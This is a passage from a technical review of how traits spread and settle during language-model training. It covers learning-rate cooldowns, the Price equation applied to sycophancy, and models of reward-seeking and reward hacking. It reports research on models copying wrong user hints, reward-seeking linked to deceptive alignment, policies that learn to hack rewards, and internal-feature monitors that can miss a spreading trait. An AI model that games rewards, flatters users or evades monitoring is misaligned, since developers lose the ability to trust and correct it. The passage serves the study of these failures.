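Here σ² is the average squared size of the bounces, and it is chosen to be the one value that keeps the sharpness at exactly 2/η. The average weights then move downhill on the loss, minus any part of the movement that would raise the sharpness above this threshold, so they move along the boundary of the stable region.

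The loss at the average weights never rises along this path. The loss at the actual weights is higher because they bounce between the walls of a valley while their average moves along its floor. If the floor falls while the bounces grow, the measured loss can stay flat even though the network is making steady progress.

The central flow accurately predicted the paths of several kinds of network, but it is less accurate for very large steps and after large spikes in the loss. Its derivation is informal and assumes that every update uses the entire dataset. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) provides a more careful one. The 2/η threshold is also approximate. According to *Edge Flow* (2026), the sharpness settles somewhat above it once several directions are unstable.

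Large language models may train at the edge of stability, but this is less certain. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) note in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* that there is no definitive proof. These models learn from random batches, usually see each text only once, and use optimisers that adjust their steps to the curvature.

### How lowering the step size changes a language model

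According to the edge-of-stability account, lowering the step size towards zero at the end of a run should shrink the bouncing, which lowers the loss quickly. It should also raise the threshold 2/η, which allows the network to enter sharper regions. Experiments on language models have found both effects.

The effects are easiest to see under a warmup–stable–decay schedule, which holds the step size constant for most of the run and lowers it only in a final cooldown. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes an 8.6-billion-parameter model trained this way. The developers split off branches from the main run and lowered the step size to zero in each, ending at about 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 trillion tokens (pieces of text). Benchmark scores rose rapidly as soon as each cooldown began. The last cooldown took 100,000 steps, about 3% of the first training phase, so a checkpoint from just before it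 would have had nearly as much training as the finished model but been noticeably less capable.

In *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler*, Dremov, Hägele and colleagues (2025) started from one checkpoint of a 210-million-parameter model and found that the final prediction error depended on the curve along which they lowered the step size during the cooldown. The cooldown also changed which training data the model predicted best. Before it, the model was markedly better on the most recent batches. The last batches of the cooldown had little influence because the steps were close to zero by then.

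Models also become more fragile during the cooldown. Rofin and colleagues added random noise to the weights and measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after. In SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and Apertus (8 billion), the divergence was flat while the step size was constant and rose sharply during the cooldown. At the same point, SmolLM3 began to lose more of its general abilities when fine-tuned. The timing suggests that the cooldown was responsible, though the researchers acknowledge they haven't proved this.

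Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, found the same pattern for quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits so that it needs less memory. The damage from quantising SmolLM3 stayed roughly constant over about 11 trillion tokens of training, then rose sharply during the cooldown. When they started cooldowns at several points in the training of a 160-million-parameter model, the damage was similar after each one, regardless of how much data the model had seen. A developer who tested quantisation only on a checkpoint from before the cooldown would therefore underestimate how much it harms the released model.

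A cooldown can lower a model's pretraining loss but make the model perform worse after fine-tuning. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, with and without a cooldown. The models without a cooldown ended pretraining with losses that were higher by 0.071 and 0.127, respectively, but after fine-tuning they scored 0.3 and 1.1 points higher than the best models with one. The 0.3-point gap is small, but the result held when the researchers added mid-training or trained the smaller model on far more data. The 1-billion-parameter models with a cooldown were also two to three times sharper than those without.

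The effect of a cooldown is sometimes easy to predict. In *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025), lowering the step size improved the loss by a nearly constant 2.45%. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) reports that a cooldown mostly preserved the ranking of 100-million-parameter models that differed in how gradually training had started. In these cases, developers can compare losses before the cooldown and expect similar conclusions after it. But they can't use either result to correct a measurement of a trait such as sycophancy, because the trait may not change in proportion to the loss.

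### Four checks for settling

To measure drift, the developer can give several checkpoints the same prompts and record the trait of interest at each one. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) chooses benchmarks for a Hindi model using two statistics that are also useful here: the average absolute change between checkpoints, and the rank correlation between score and training step. For example, if the rate of sycophantic answers goes 10%, 12%, 10%, 12% in one run and 10%, 12%, 14%, 16% in another, the average change is 2 points in both, but the correlation is much higher in the second run, where the trait is clearly drifting.

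Some variation between checkpoints is normal. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Signal and Noise* that scores on ARC-Challenge, a science test, varied by 1.7 points over the last 30 checkpoints of 1-billion-parameter models. Comparing individual answers also helps, because two checkpoints can each be sycophantic on 10% of prompts but on entirely different ones.

If the trait passes the check, any drift over that period was too small to detect. With separate samples of 1,000 prompts per checkpoint and a rate near 10%, a difference of 2.5 points could easily be chance. Drift of half a point per checkpoint would be undetectable between consecutive checkpoints but would add up to 10 points over 20 checkpoints. The developer should run this check while the step size is still substantial, because a model whose step size is nearly zero will pass whether or not it has settled.

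To **branch the run and lower the step size**, the developer copies a checkpoint, puts one copy through the planned cooldown, and continues the other for the same number of steps at the constant step size. Both should see the same data. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a Tamil language model whose developers changed the data mix and the context length just as the cooldown began, so they couldn't tell which change had lowered the loss.

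If the trait is the same in both branches, measurements taken before that cooldown are a reasonable guide to the model after it. The trait could still be drifting slowly in both branches, so a match doesn't show that it has settled. Fine-tuning or quantisation could also change it, so the developer should apply those stages to the cooled-down branch and check the trait again.

Training a branch for longer at the constant step size can reveal changes that the original run was too short to show. In an experiment in *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining* (2026), one model had weight decay only early in training and another had none. The first model's loss was 0.0237 nats higher at update 8,000 but 0.0373 nats lower by update 14,400.

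Passing this check shows that the trait was stable during the extension. The trait could still change later, because networks sometimes keep a temporary solution for a long time before replacing it. If the developer plans to train the released model further, the extension should be at least as long as that training and use the same objective.

**Repeating the run with other seeds** helps because even a run that has settled may be unrepresentative. A seed fixes the random choices in a run, such as the initial weights and data order. According to *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (2022), runs from different starting points generally have different long-run averages. If repeating the whole run would take too much compute, the developer can repeat only the branches, with the data in a different order, but this doesn't test the effect of the initial weights.

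In experiments by Heineman and colleagues, benchmark scores that varied more between late checkpoints also tended to vary more between seeds. A developer can therefore use checkpoint noise to help decide which measurements most need repeating, but can't use it to detect an outcome that appears only under another seed.

If runs with different seeds all give the same result, it is less likely to be an accident of one seed. Five runs can still miss even a common outcome, since one that occurs for 45% of seeds would be absent from all five about one time in twenty. Agreement between seeds also doesn't show that any of the runs has settled, because they could all be at the same stage of the same slow change.

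## Tracking a behaviour through training, step by step

A developer who can't show that a run has settled can still measure how each update changes a trait. One tool is the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how the average value of a trait changes between generations of a population. It applies to one step at a time, so it works whether or not the steps lead to an equilibrium. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives it for language models, with outputs in place of organisms and updates in place of generations.

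### The Price equation for one update

Let Prₜ(x, a) be the probability that prompt x comes up and the model at step t responds with output a. A scoring function s(x, a) gives each prompt and output a number for the trait, such as 1 for a flattering answer and 0 for a plain one. The trait level is the average score:

Tₜ = Σ Prₜ(x, a) sₜ(x, a)

An update changes the probabilities. Write ω for the factor by which it multiplies each one, so that ω = 1.2 means an output has become 20% more likely. The new probabilities must add up to one, so ω averages exactly 1 under the old probabilities. The new trait level is the average of ωsₜ₊₁, again under the old probabilities. If Δs is the change in an output's score, then sₜ₊₁ = sₜ + Δs, and the change in the trait level is

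ΔT = E[ωsₜ] − E[sₜ] + E[ωΔs].

Because E[ω] = 1, the first two terms equal E[ωsₜ] − E[ω]E[sₜ], which is the definition of a covariance. This gives the Price equation:

ΔT = Cov(ω, sₜ) + E[ωΔs]

The first term, selection, is positive if outputs with more of the trait became more likely. The second, transmission, is the average change in the scores, weighted by how common each output is after the update.

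The derivation assumes only that an update never makes an impossible output possible. A language model that samples from its full distribution satisfies this, because it gives every text a nonzero probability. If the developer restricts sampling to the most likely words, an update could make previously excluded outputs possible.

Suppose a model answers a prompt in one of four ways, and an update makes the correct answers 20% more likely and the wrong ones 20% less likely.

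| Output | Probability before | ω | Probability after | Flattery score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, flattering | 0.40 | 1.2 | 0.48 | 1 |
| Correct, plain | 0.10 | 1.2 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Wrong, flattering | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 1 |
| Wrong, plain | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0 |

The rate of flattery rises from 50% to 56%, although the update depended only on correctness. The average of ω times the score is 0.4 × 1.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.56. Subtracting 1 × 0.5 gives a covariance of 0.06, which is the whole change. Flattery spread because it was already more common among correct answers than wrong ones. If it had been equally common in both, the covariance would have been zero.

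The transmission term is zero in this example because the score depends only on the text, so the same answer gets the same flattery score whichever checkpoint wrote it. This holds for any trait that the developer scores from the prompt and output alone, as long as the scoring rule stays the same. Replacing the grader halfway through a run would make the transmission term nonzero.

A trait defined on a model's internal activity behaves differently because that activity depends on the weights as well as the text. Suppose the score is the strength of an internal signal, which the update weakens from 1 to 0.9 on flattering answers. Selection still contributes +0.06. After the update, 56% of answers are flattering and each scores 0.1 less, so transmission contributes −0.056. The average signal rises by only 0.004. A developer monitoring that average would see almost no change, even though the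 model has become noticeably more flattering.

### Estimating the change from samples

A language model has too many possible outputs to list, so Soubki and colleagues estimate the selection term from samples. They draw outputs from one checkpoint, run the same texts through the next checkpoint to get their new probabilities, and calculate the covariance between the probability ratios and the trait scores.

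For a trait defined on outputs, a developer could also sample from both checkpoints and count how often the trait appears. The two methods estimate the same number, but the Price estimate is less noisy when the update is small, because it uses the same outputs on both sides of the comparison. For example, if the trait appears in 10% of outputs, the difference between two separate samples of 1,000 has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. If ω typically varies by about 0.3 and is roughly unrelated to the trait, the Price estimate from 1,000 samples has a standard error of about 0.3 points.

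This advantage disappears over longer stretches because the errors accumulate. The sum of 20 such estimates is again uncertain by about 1.3 points. The Price estimate is therefore most useful for finding when a trait changed. For the total change over a run, counting at the beginning and end works about as well.

### Traits that spread without being the target

Soubki and colleagues call what happened to flattery in the example "trait hitchhiking". Training makes a trait more or less common by shifting probability between outputs, even though the reward doesn't explicitly target that trait. They compare this to Dmitry Belyaev's silver fox experiment, which began in 1959. Belyaev bred the foxes only for tameness, but within a few generations they also had floppy ears and curled tails.

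A trait is a positive hitchhiker over a stretch of training if its average selection term is above zero, and a negative one if it is below. The label depends on the stopping point, so a trait that spreads for 50 updates and then declines could be a positive hitchhiker at update 50 and a negative one at update 200. The definition also counts traits that spread by luck, for example because a few flattering answers happened to earn a reward.

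Soubki and colleagues first tested the equation on a policy small enough to calculate exactly, with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. Every action had a hidden quality that alone determined its chance of a reward. Some actions also had a trait, which the researchers made more or less common among high-quality actions. They trained the policy for 2,000 updates with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each answer's reward with the average for its group. The trait spread when it was positively correlated with quality and declined when the correlation was negative.

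The exact Price calculation matched the trait's path perfectly because the equation is an identity. The sampled version was not guaranteed to match. With at least 64 samples per update, its estimated total was within 0.0052 of the true one at the end of training. With fewer samples, the error reached 0.0244.

**Sycophancy in a small language model.** The next experiment trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on four-option arithmetic questions, such as (36 + 22) × 6, each with a hint from the user suggesting one of the options. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, regardless of the hint. Soubki and colleagues trained the model with hints that were correct 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, and trained a control without hints. They ran each condition with three seeds. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight responses to each question.

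Counting how often the model agrees with a wrong hint would overstate its sycophancy, because a model that is bad at arithmetic would sometimes make the same mistake without the hint. Soubki and colleagues therefore gave the model 512 test questions in two versions, each with a different wrong hint. They measured how often the model chose a wrong option when the user suggested it, and subtracted how often it chose that option when the user suggested the other one. The result is 0 if the model ignores hints, even if it guesses at random, and 1 if it always copies them.

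One of the three models trained with hints that were right half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint, as did two of the three at 75% and two of the three at 90%. The effect stayed near zero when hints were right less than half the time and in the control, which learned to answer 99% of the questions correctly when they came without a hint. In every condition, the summed Price estimates, averaged over seeds, ended within 0.016 of the directly measured change.

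The pattern makes sense given how copying affected reward. A model that can't yet do the arithmetic gets a quarter of the questions right by guessing, but three quarters by copying hints that are right 75% of the time. Copying hints that are right 25% of the time does no better than guessing. The reward function had no term for hints, but following them still raised the reward when they were usually right. Sycophancy was therefore closer to a shortcut than to a side effect such as a fox's floppy ears, and it differed from the trait in the tabular test, which had no effect on reward.

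Soubki and colleagues suggest suppressing an unwanted hitchhiker by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the trait appears. They haven't tested this, and it only helps with traits the developer has thought to measure. They also recommend checking for such traits throughout training, not just at the final checkpoint.

**Features inside a model.** To test the equation on internal traits, Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems. They read the model's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks the activity into thousands of features, few of which are active at once. A feature's score for an answer was its highest activation anywhere in the answer. Before training, they chose five features that were positively correlated with correct answers, five that were negatively correlated, and five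 that were almost uncorrelated.

Training changed only the layers after layer 12, where the features were measured, so the same text always produced the same activity at layer 12 and the transmission term was zero. Over 20 updates, the positively correlated features generally became more active and the negatively correlated ones less active. Across the ten correlated features, the Price estimates of the change at each update had a correlation of 0.98 with direct measurements.

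The features stopped changing much after three to five updates, but the model's accuracy on its training questions kept improving, from 16% to 63% between the first and last few updates. In the continued Olmo 3 run, too, one measurement levelled off while another was still changing.

In a second version, Soubki and colleagues trained every layer, so the score for a given text could change. The average size of transmission was now 55% of the observed change for the positively correlated features, but only 2% for the negatively correlated ones.

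For one feature, the two terms had opposite signs, as in the flattery example. Its average activation fell by about 0.05 to 0.06 over the first three updates. Selection raised it by about 0.10 because the model was producing more of the kind of text that activated the feature. Transmission lowered it by about 0.15 because the same text now activated the feature less. A monitor built on an internal feature can therefore show a trait declining while the associated outputs spread, so Soubki and colleagues suggest rechecking such monitors as training proceeds.

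The second version also exposed a weakness in the sampling method. To save compute, the researchers compared checkpoints three updates apart. Between the first two checkpoints, the probabilities changed so much that a handful of outputs dominated the estimate, and the 512 samples were only as informative as about 6 to 12 equally weighted ones.

They checked the results with fresh samples from both checkpoints. Scoring the later checkpoint's outputs with the earlier checkpoint's activity isolates selection, and rescoring the same outputs with the later checkpoint's activity isolates transmission. This confirmed the opposite signs in all three runs. But for one of the uncorrelated features, it gave a selection term of −0.042 in a run where the original estimate was +0.009. Developers should use this direct method instead of probability ratios when saved checkpoints are far apart.

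### Which traits are likely to spread

The Price equation measures the pressure on a trait but doesn't explain where that pressure comes from. The behavioral selection model is an attempt to explain it. The model treats an AI model's possible motivations and habits of thought, called cognitive patterns, as competitors. A pattern becomes more common to the extent that the behaviour it causes leads training to reinforce it. The outcome also depends on the priors, or how likely each pattern was at the start.

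This resembles Bayesian updating, in which evidence reweights prior probabilities. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) notes that the algebra is the same if scores don't change. The new probability of each type is then proportional to its old probability times its fitness, just as a posterior is proportional to a prior times a likelihood.

*Physics of RL* turns this idea into a set of equations. Its main example is reward-seeking, in which a model habitually reasons about how to get a high reward and acts accordingly. The post focuses on reward-seeking because it can do well throughout training and then generalise badly. The post also describes it as a necessary condition for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training only to protect its own goals, though some commenters dispute that it is necessary.

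The post divides training into environments, each a type of task with its own reward. In a given environment, the model's expected reward is

R = p·r + (1 − p)·l.

Here p is the probability that the model reasons about reward, r is the average reward it earns when it does, and l is the average when it doesn't. The post calls r the reward-seeking skill and l the local skill, because l comes from habits that work in that environment but may not work elsewhere. The difference r − l is the skill gap. While it is positive, training makes reward-seeking more common.

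Each skill also improves with practice, at a speed that depends on its learnability and on how often the model uses it. Both skills can eventually earn the full reward, at which point the gap is zero and p stops changing. The model's final behaviour therefore depends on what happened during the transient. Reward-seeking can win because it starts with a lead that the local skill is slow to close, or because it starts level but improves much faster.

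The starting probability matters a great deal because a model rarely gets to reinforce a habit that it rarely tries. Suppose the model follows the gradient of its expected reward, and its log-odds of reward-seeking are z. Then

dz/dt = p(1 − p)(r − l),

which is close to zero when p is small. With a constant skill gap, a habit that starts at 1 in 10,000 takes about ten times as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 1 in 1,000. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* also explores how the starting model shapes the result, including through these rich-get-richer dynamics.

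Now suppose the model trains in many environments at once. Transfer is the extent to which learning in one environment changes behaviour in the others. If reward-seeking transfers well and local skills don't, every new environment adds to the pressure for reward-seeking, while the model still has to learn each local skill separately. The critical diversity is the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking comes to dominate. In the post's calculations, it rises as the starting probability falls, following a roughly straight line on a log-log plot.

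A rough calculation suggests why. With full transfer, N similar environments make a rare habit spread about N times as fast, but a local skill still takes as long to close the gap. A habit that starts ten times rarer spreads a tenth as fast, so it needs about ten times as many environments to spread before the local skill closes the gap.

The post also simulates up to 10,000 varied environments, with more transfer between similar ones. Reward-seeking again became more likely as the number of environments grew, if it gave an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as the local skills.

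*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) addresses the same problem with a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition. Teun van der Weij and collaborators at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research developed it to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. If developers knew where the pressure towards a misaligned trait came from, they could address that cause instead of penalising the trait. The researchers report that they verified the framework empirically across different models and reinforcement-learning pipelines.

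*Physics of RL* predicts that variety favours reward-seeking, assuming that training continues until the skills stop improving. Variety could still have this effect under a fixed budget. If a developer divides 1,000 updates among 10 environments, each local skill gets 100 updates of practice. With 100 environments, each gets only 10. A habit that transfers fully benefits from all 1,000 in both cases. However, a fixed budget could also end the run before any strategy becomes dominant.

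Training on more varied environments doesn't necessarily produce a reward-seeker. A commenter on *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic also generalises well across environments, so the model's logic applies equally to useful general skills. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that would do well under selection, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. Developers may be able to arrange training so that aligned motivations earn nearly as much reward.

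The model may also learn to behave differently in different environments. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* considers training that alternates between objectives, and argues that the result depends on how easily the model can tell the environments apart and how much pressure there is to reuse the same internal machinery. The possible results it identifies include generalists, conditional policies, and strategy churn, in which no strategy stays dominant. A conditional policy would break the toy model's assumption of strong transfer.

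### From accounting to forecasting

The main objection to the Price equation is that it can't predict anything on its own. Calculating ω requires the probabilities after the update, and by then the developer can measure the trait directly. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* makes the same point about the equation in general. Soubki and colleagues accept the objection and describe their method as accounting. The close match between their estimates and measurements is therefore evidence that the sampling works, but it doesn't show that a trait's future is predictable.

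In the hint experiment, at 75% accuracy, two seeds produced models that copied almost every wrong hint and the third didn't. The Price estimates tracked the runs to both outcomes, but the equation can't predict which outcome a new seed will produce.

To make a forecast, a researcher first has to assume a rule that determines ω. The replicator dynamic is one such rule. If each output has a fixed payoff f and a fixed trait score s, the trait level changes at the rate

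dT/dt = Cov(f, s).

The developer can estimate this covariance from the current checkpoint alone and use it to forecast the next small step. To forecast further ahead, the developer needs to know how the covariance will change. Under the same assumptions, it changes at the rate E[(f − f̄)²(s − s̄)], where the bars denote averages. The rate of change of that quantity depends on a still more complicated average, and the sequence never ends. An assumption that cuts this sequence off is called a closure.

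A simple closure for the flattery example assumes that every later update multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 1.5, as the first did, and that the rate of flattery stays at 80% among correct answers and 20% among wrong ones. The overall rate of flattery is then 0.2 + 0.6c, where c is the share of correct answers. After ten updates, c is about 98% and flattery is at 79%, close to its limit of 80%. Adding the first update's gain of 6 percentage points ten times would instead give an impossible 110%.

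This forecast fails if the model's style changes separately from its accuracy. The same weights produce every answer, so rewarding brief answers to other prompts could make the correct answers to this prompt less flattering.

The choice of rule also affects how much a lower starting frequency delays a habit's spread. Under the replicator dynamic, a habit that starts at 1 in 10,000 takes about a third longer to reach 50% than one that starts at 1 in 1,000. Under the gradient rule in the previous section, it takes ten times as long. Both rules predict that the habit will spread, but this could happen before the stopping point under one rule and after it under the other.

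The available tests support forecasts of direction better than forecasts of size or timing. In the experiment with internal features, correlations measured before training generally predicted the right direction of change over the next 20 updates. But they didn't predict that the features would level off within the first five, so extrapolating the early changes would have given a badly wrong forecast.

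*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how a model can pick up a hidden trait from another model that judges and scores its answers. In one set of 48 combinations of judges and traits, a measurement on the starting model helped predict the direction of the effect. The average transfer was positive where the measurement was positive, and negative elsewhere. Across the study's nine experimental conditions, however, none of the starting measurements reliably predicted the size of the transfer. Nine conditions are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. The measurements could also change sign during training. In four pairs of runs, one measure of alignment fell from +0.26 to −0.38, and the trait still transferred in all four.

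Evidence from real training runs is mixed on whether training increases reward-seeking. Apollo Research and OpenAI found signs that reward-seeking increased during one run, but vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, did not find the effect in Olmo 3. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, finds the framework in *Physics of RL* helpful for separating a model's motivations from its actions, but urges humility about our current ability to predict how training affects motivations.

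*Physics of RL* contains only calculations and simulations, and acknowledges that several of its assumptions are unrealistic. For example, it assumes that getting better at a task in the ordinary way doesn't help a model that is reasoning about reward. The post argues that existing training runs are too complicated to test such assumptions one by one, and proposes building small test models instead. Researchers would fine-tune a language model so that it sometimes reasons about reward, then train it in one environment at a time to measure the skill gap, the learnabilities and the transfer. They could then train it in several environments together and check whether reward-seeking wins from a lower starting probability, as the equations predict.

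## Identifying a long transient and estimating how long it lasts

Two plausible learning rules can give different predictions of when a rare habit will take over, so a developer needs to estimate how long the current behaviour can last. Ecologists have studied a similar problem, because populations can look stable for dozens of generations and then collapse without any change in their environment. *Transient phenomena in ecology* (Hastings, Abbott and colleagues, 2018) sorted such cases by mechanism. *Long transients in ecology* (Morozov, Abbott and colleagues, 2020) collected formulas for how long each kind lasts.

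Morozov and colleagues define long transients for systems whose parameters, such as birth and death rates, stay constant. Such a system is in a long transient if it stays in one apparently stable regime for a long time and then leaves it quickly, or if it changes very slowly compared with its own rhythms, such as the period of its oscillations. They also require that changing the fixed value of some parameter can make the transient arbitrarily long. The relation between that parameter and the duration differs between mechanisms, so it helps to tell the mechanisms apart.

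### Ghost attractors

A ghost attractor is a region where change is very slow because the system is close to having an attractor there. The standard example is

dx/dt = e + x².

If e is negative, there are two rest points, one attracting and one repelling. They merge when e reaches zero and disappear when e is positive. But if e is slightly positive, x still changes slowly near zero. The time to pass from far on the left to far on the right is the integral of dx/(e + x²), which is π/√e. This is 31 for e = 0.01 and 314 for e = 0.0001, so a system a hundred times closer to the tipping point takes ten times as long. The system spends half of that time with x between −√e and √e.

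The best-documented ecological case of a long transient involves about 70 shallow lakes in the Netherlands. Lowering the water level let plants take over, and the lakes turned clear. When the water rose again, the clear state was no longer stable. Some lakes turned murky at once, but others stayed clear for more than four years.

Morozov and colleagues use a model of oxygen and plankton in the ocean to show how misleading this can be. Just past the tipping point, the oxygen level stays within 10% of its old equilibrium from about time 30 to time 300, then collapses. Adding plankton during this period would only delay the collapse, because the equilibrium no longer exists. Preventing the collapse would require changing the conditions that removed the equilibrium.

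### Slow passage by a saddle

A saddle does exist as a rest point, but it holds paths only temporarily. Let y be a system's distance from the path that leads straight into the saddle. Near the saddle, y grows at a rate λy, so it reaches a distance L after

t = (1/λ) ln(L/y₀),

where y₀ is the starting distance. With λ = 0.1 and L = 1, a system that starts at 0.01 leaves after 46 units of time, and one that starts at 0.0001 leaves after 92. Starting a hundred times closer therefore adds 46 units, whereas halving λ doubles the whole duration.

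In some laboratory populations of flour beetles, numbers stayed almost constant for about 15 generations, or 70 weeks, before large oscillations began. A model that describes these beetles accurately has a saddle near those population sizes. Only some of the populations stayed near it, although all had started with similar numbers of beetles.

A system can also pass several saddles in turn. When three species compete as in rock-paper-scissors, each dominates for a while before the next displaces it. In the standard model, each period of dominance is longer than the last by a constant factor, much like the lengthening cycles in Shapley's game. Real populations don't slow down forever, because random disturbances keep them from getting ever closer to the saddles.

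It can be impossible to tell a saddle from an attractor by watching a system that is already close to it. If the growth rate λ is 0.001, a displacement from the saddle grows by only about 10% in 100 units of time. Hastings and colleagues distinguish saddles from ghosts mainly by history. A system usually ends up near a ghost because its conditions recently changed, but it can approach a saddle without such a change, and may do so repeatedly.

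### Slow–fast systems and chaotic saddles

Some systems have parts that change at very different speeds. The fast part quickly settles into balance with the slow part, then seems not to change until the slow part has moved far enough to upset that balance. This apparently steady period lasts for a time proportional to 1/ε, where ε is the ratio of the slow speed to the fast one. For example, spruce budworms reproduce much faster than the fir trees they eat. Their numbers stay low while the foliage slowly recovers, then rise suddenly. In the model that Hastings and colleagues cite, this takes about 50 years, which is more than 50 budworm generations.

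During the slow phase, a system can trend away from its final state. Morozov and colleagues describe a model of two competing species in which one changes 500 times faster than the other. For the first 20 time units, the fast species seems to be dying out, but it ends up as the only survivor.

A chaotic saddle is a region in which a path moves irregularly for a long time before leaving through a narrow exit. It often forms when a change in conditions opens an exit from a chaotic attractor. In a model of a food, its consumer and a predator, the predator population can fluctuate chaotically and survive indefinitely when the food's carrying capacity is 0.99. At 1.00, the same fluctuations continue for a long time before the predator dies out.

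The average duration usually grows as a power of 1/(q − q_c), where q is the parameter and q_c is the tipping point. In some systems, called supertransients, it grows as the exponential of such a power. Individual durations vary widely around this average. If a path has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaving in each unit of time, it stays for 1,000 units on average, but one path in ten leaves within about 105 units and another one in ten stays for more than 2,300. A path that has already lasted 1,000 units is no more likely to leave in the next unit than it was at the start. The evidence for chaotic saddles in both reviews comes mostly from models, and neither includes a field case with a measured duration.

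### Space, delay and high dimension

An invading species advancing at speed c takes time L/c to cross a region of length L, and an observer at the far end sees no change until the front arrives. Transients can last far longer when many patches of habitat interact. The average duration grows either as a power of the number of patches, N, or exponentially with N, depending on how strongly the patches are linked. If the duration were exp(0.1N), doubling the patches from 50 to 100 would raise it from about 150 to 22,000.

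When the transient's duration grows as a power of N, statistics such as the degree of chaos drift gradually during the transient, so someone who watches long enough could notice the change. When the duration grows exponentially with N, these statistics stay constant until the transient ends abruptly.

Delays, such as the time an animal takes to mature, can also prolong a transient. In one model of a single species, the duration was proportional to the delay. In another, large oscillations lasted for hundreds of generations before suddenly becoming much smaller.

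Systems with many interacting parts seem especially prone to long transients, often for unclear reasons. Laboratory communities of microbes took 6 to 12 weeks, or 20 to 40 generations, to move between states. Grassland on abandoned Dutch farms stayed in various temporary states for nine years. Hastings and colleagues note that the precise mechanism in the microbial communities is unknown because these communities contain dozens of species and several timescales.

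Ecologists can find out whether a population is in a transient by fitting a model to its history and running the model forward from the present. Researchers did this to predict delayed extinctions of butterflies in Britain. Hastings and colleagues warn that existing methods can miss an approaching shift and can also raise false alarms.

### How long a faithful policy lasts

Geodesic built a toy model of reinforcement learning that shows how much a transient's duration can depend on the starting point. The policy can fail, which earns 0; do the task faithfully, which earns 0.8 on average because some tasks are too hard; or hack, which means getting the reward without doing the task and always earns 1. Under exact training, the policy always ends up hacking.

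Suppose the policy has stopped failing and hacks with a small probability p. The average reward is then 0.8 + 0.2p. Under the replicator dynamic,

dp/dt = 0.2p(1 − p),

so the log-odds of hacking rise at a constant rate of 0.2. Hacking reaches one half after ln((1 − p)/p)/0.2 units of time. This is the saddle formula with λ = 0.2. Always working faithfully is a saddle, because the policy approaches it as failures die out and leaves it as hacking spreads.

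Geodesic's model uses softmax policy gradient, a simple relative of the methods that developers use for language models. Each action a has an adjustable number θₐ, called its logit, and a probability πₐ proportional to exp(θₐ). Following the exact gradient of the average reward r̄ changes the logits at the rate

dθₐ/dt = πₐ(rₐ − r̄).

The logit of hacking therefore rises at the rate 0.2p(1 − p), and the logit of faithful work falls at the same rate. Their difference is the log-odds of hacking, which grows at 0.4p(1 − p). (This is twice the rate for a policy with a single adjustable number, because two numbers are now moving.) Since dp/dt is p(1 − p) times the change in the log-odds,

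dp/dt = 0.4p²(1 − p)².

Integrating from p to one half gives a time of

2.5 × [1/p − 1/(1 − p) + 2 ln((1 − p)/p)],

which is close to 2.5/p when p is small.

| Starting probability of hacking | Time to reach one half, replicator dynamic | Time to reach one half, softmax policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 23 | 270 |
| 0.001 | 35 | 2,500 |
| 0.0001 | 46 | 25,000 |

The two columns use different units of time, so we can compare how much each column grows, but not individual entries such as the 23 and the 270. When hacking is initially a hundred times rarer, the replicator time doubles, while the softmax time rises about 93-fold.

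The difference comes from the extra factor of p under softmax policy gradient. Both rules have one factor of p because training reinforces hacking only when the policy tries it. Softmax policy gradient has a second because a given change in a logit has little effect on a probability that is already close to zero. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, note that natural gradient, which corrects for this second effect, gives the replicator equation exactly.

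The change is also much more sudden under softmax policy gradient. If hacking starts at 0.01%, it stays below 1% for about 99% of the time it takes to reach 50%. Under the replicator dynamic, it stays below 1% for only half of the time it takes to reach 50%.

Suppose a developer stops two softmax runs after 1,000 units of time. The hacking rate has risen from 1% to 99.6% in the first run, but only from 0.0100% to 0.0104% in the second. Both runs have the same reward and the same eventual outcome, but the second would probably pass any test for hacking.

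Estimating the remaining time from measurements is risky unless the developer knows which rule the growth follows. Suppose hacking doubles from 0.01% to 0.02% over 1,000 updates. If its log-odds are rising at a constant rate, it will take about 12,300 more updates to reach 50%. If it follows the softmax formula, it will take only about 1,000.

### Starting point and sampling

Geodesic also started the policy in a state where it mostly failed. When faithful work and hacking were equally likely at first, the policy went on to hack. When hacking was rarer, it first learned to work faithfully and later began to hack.

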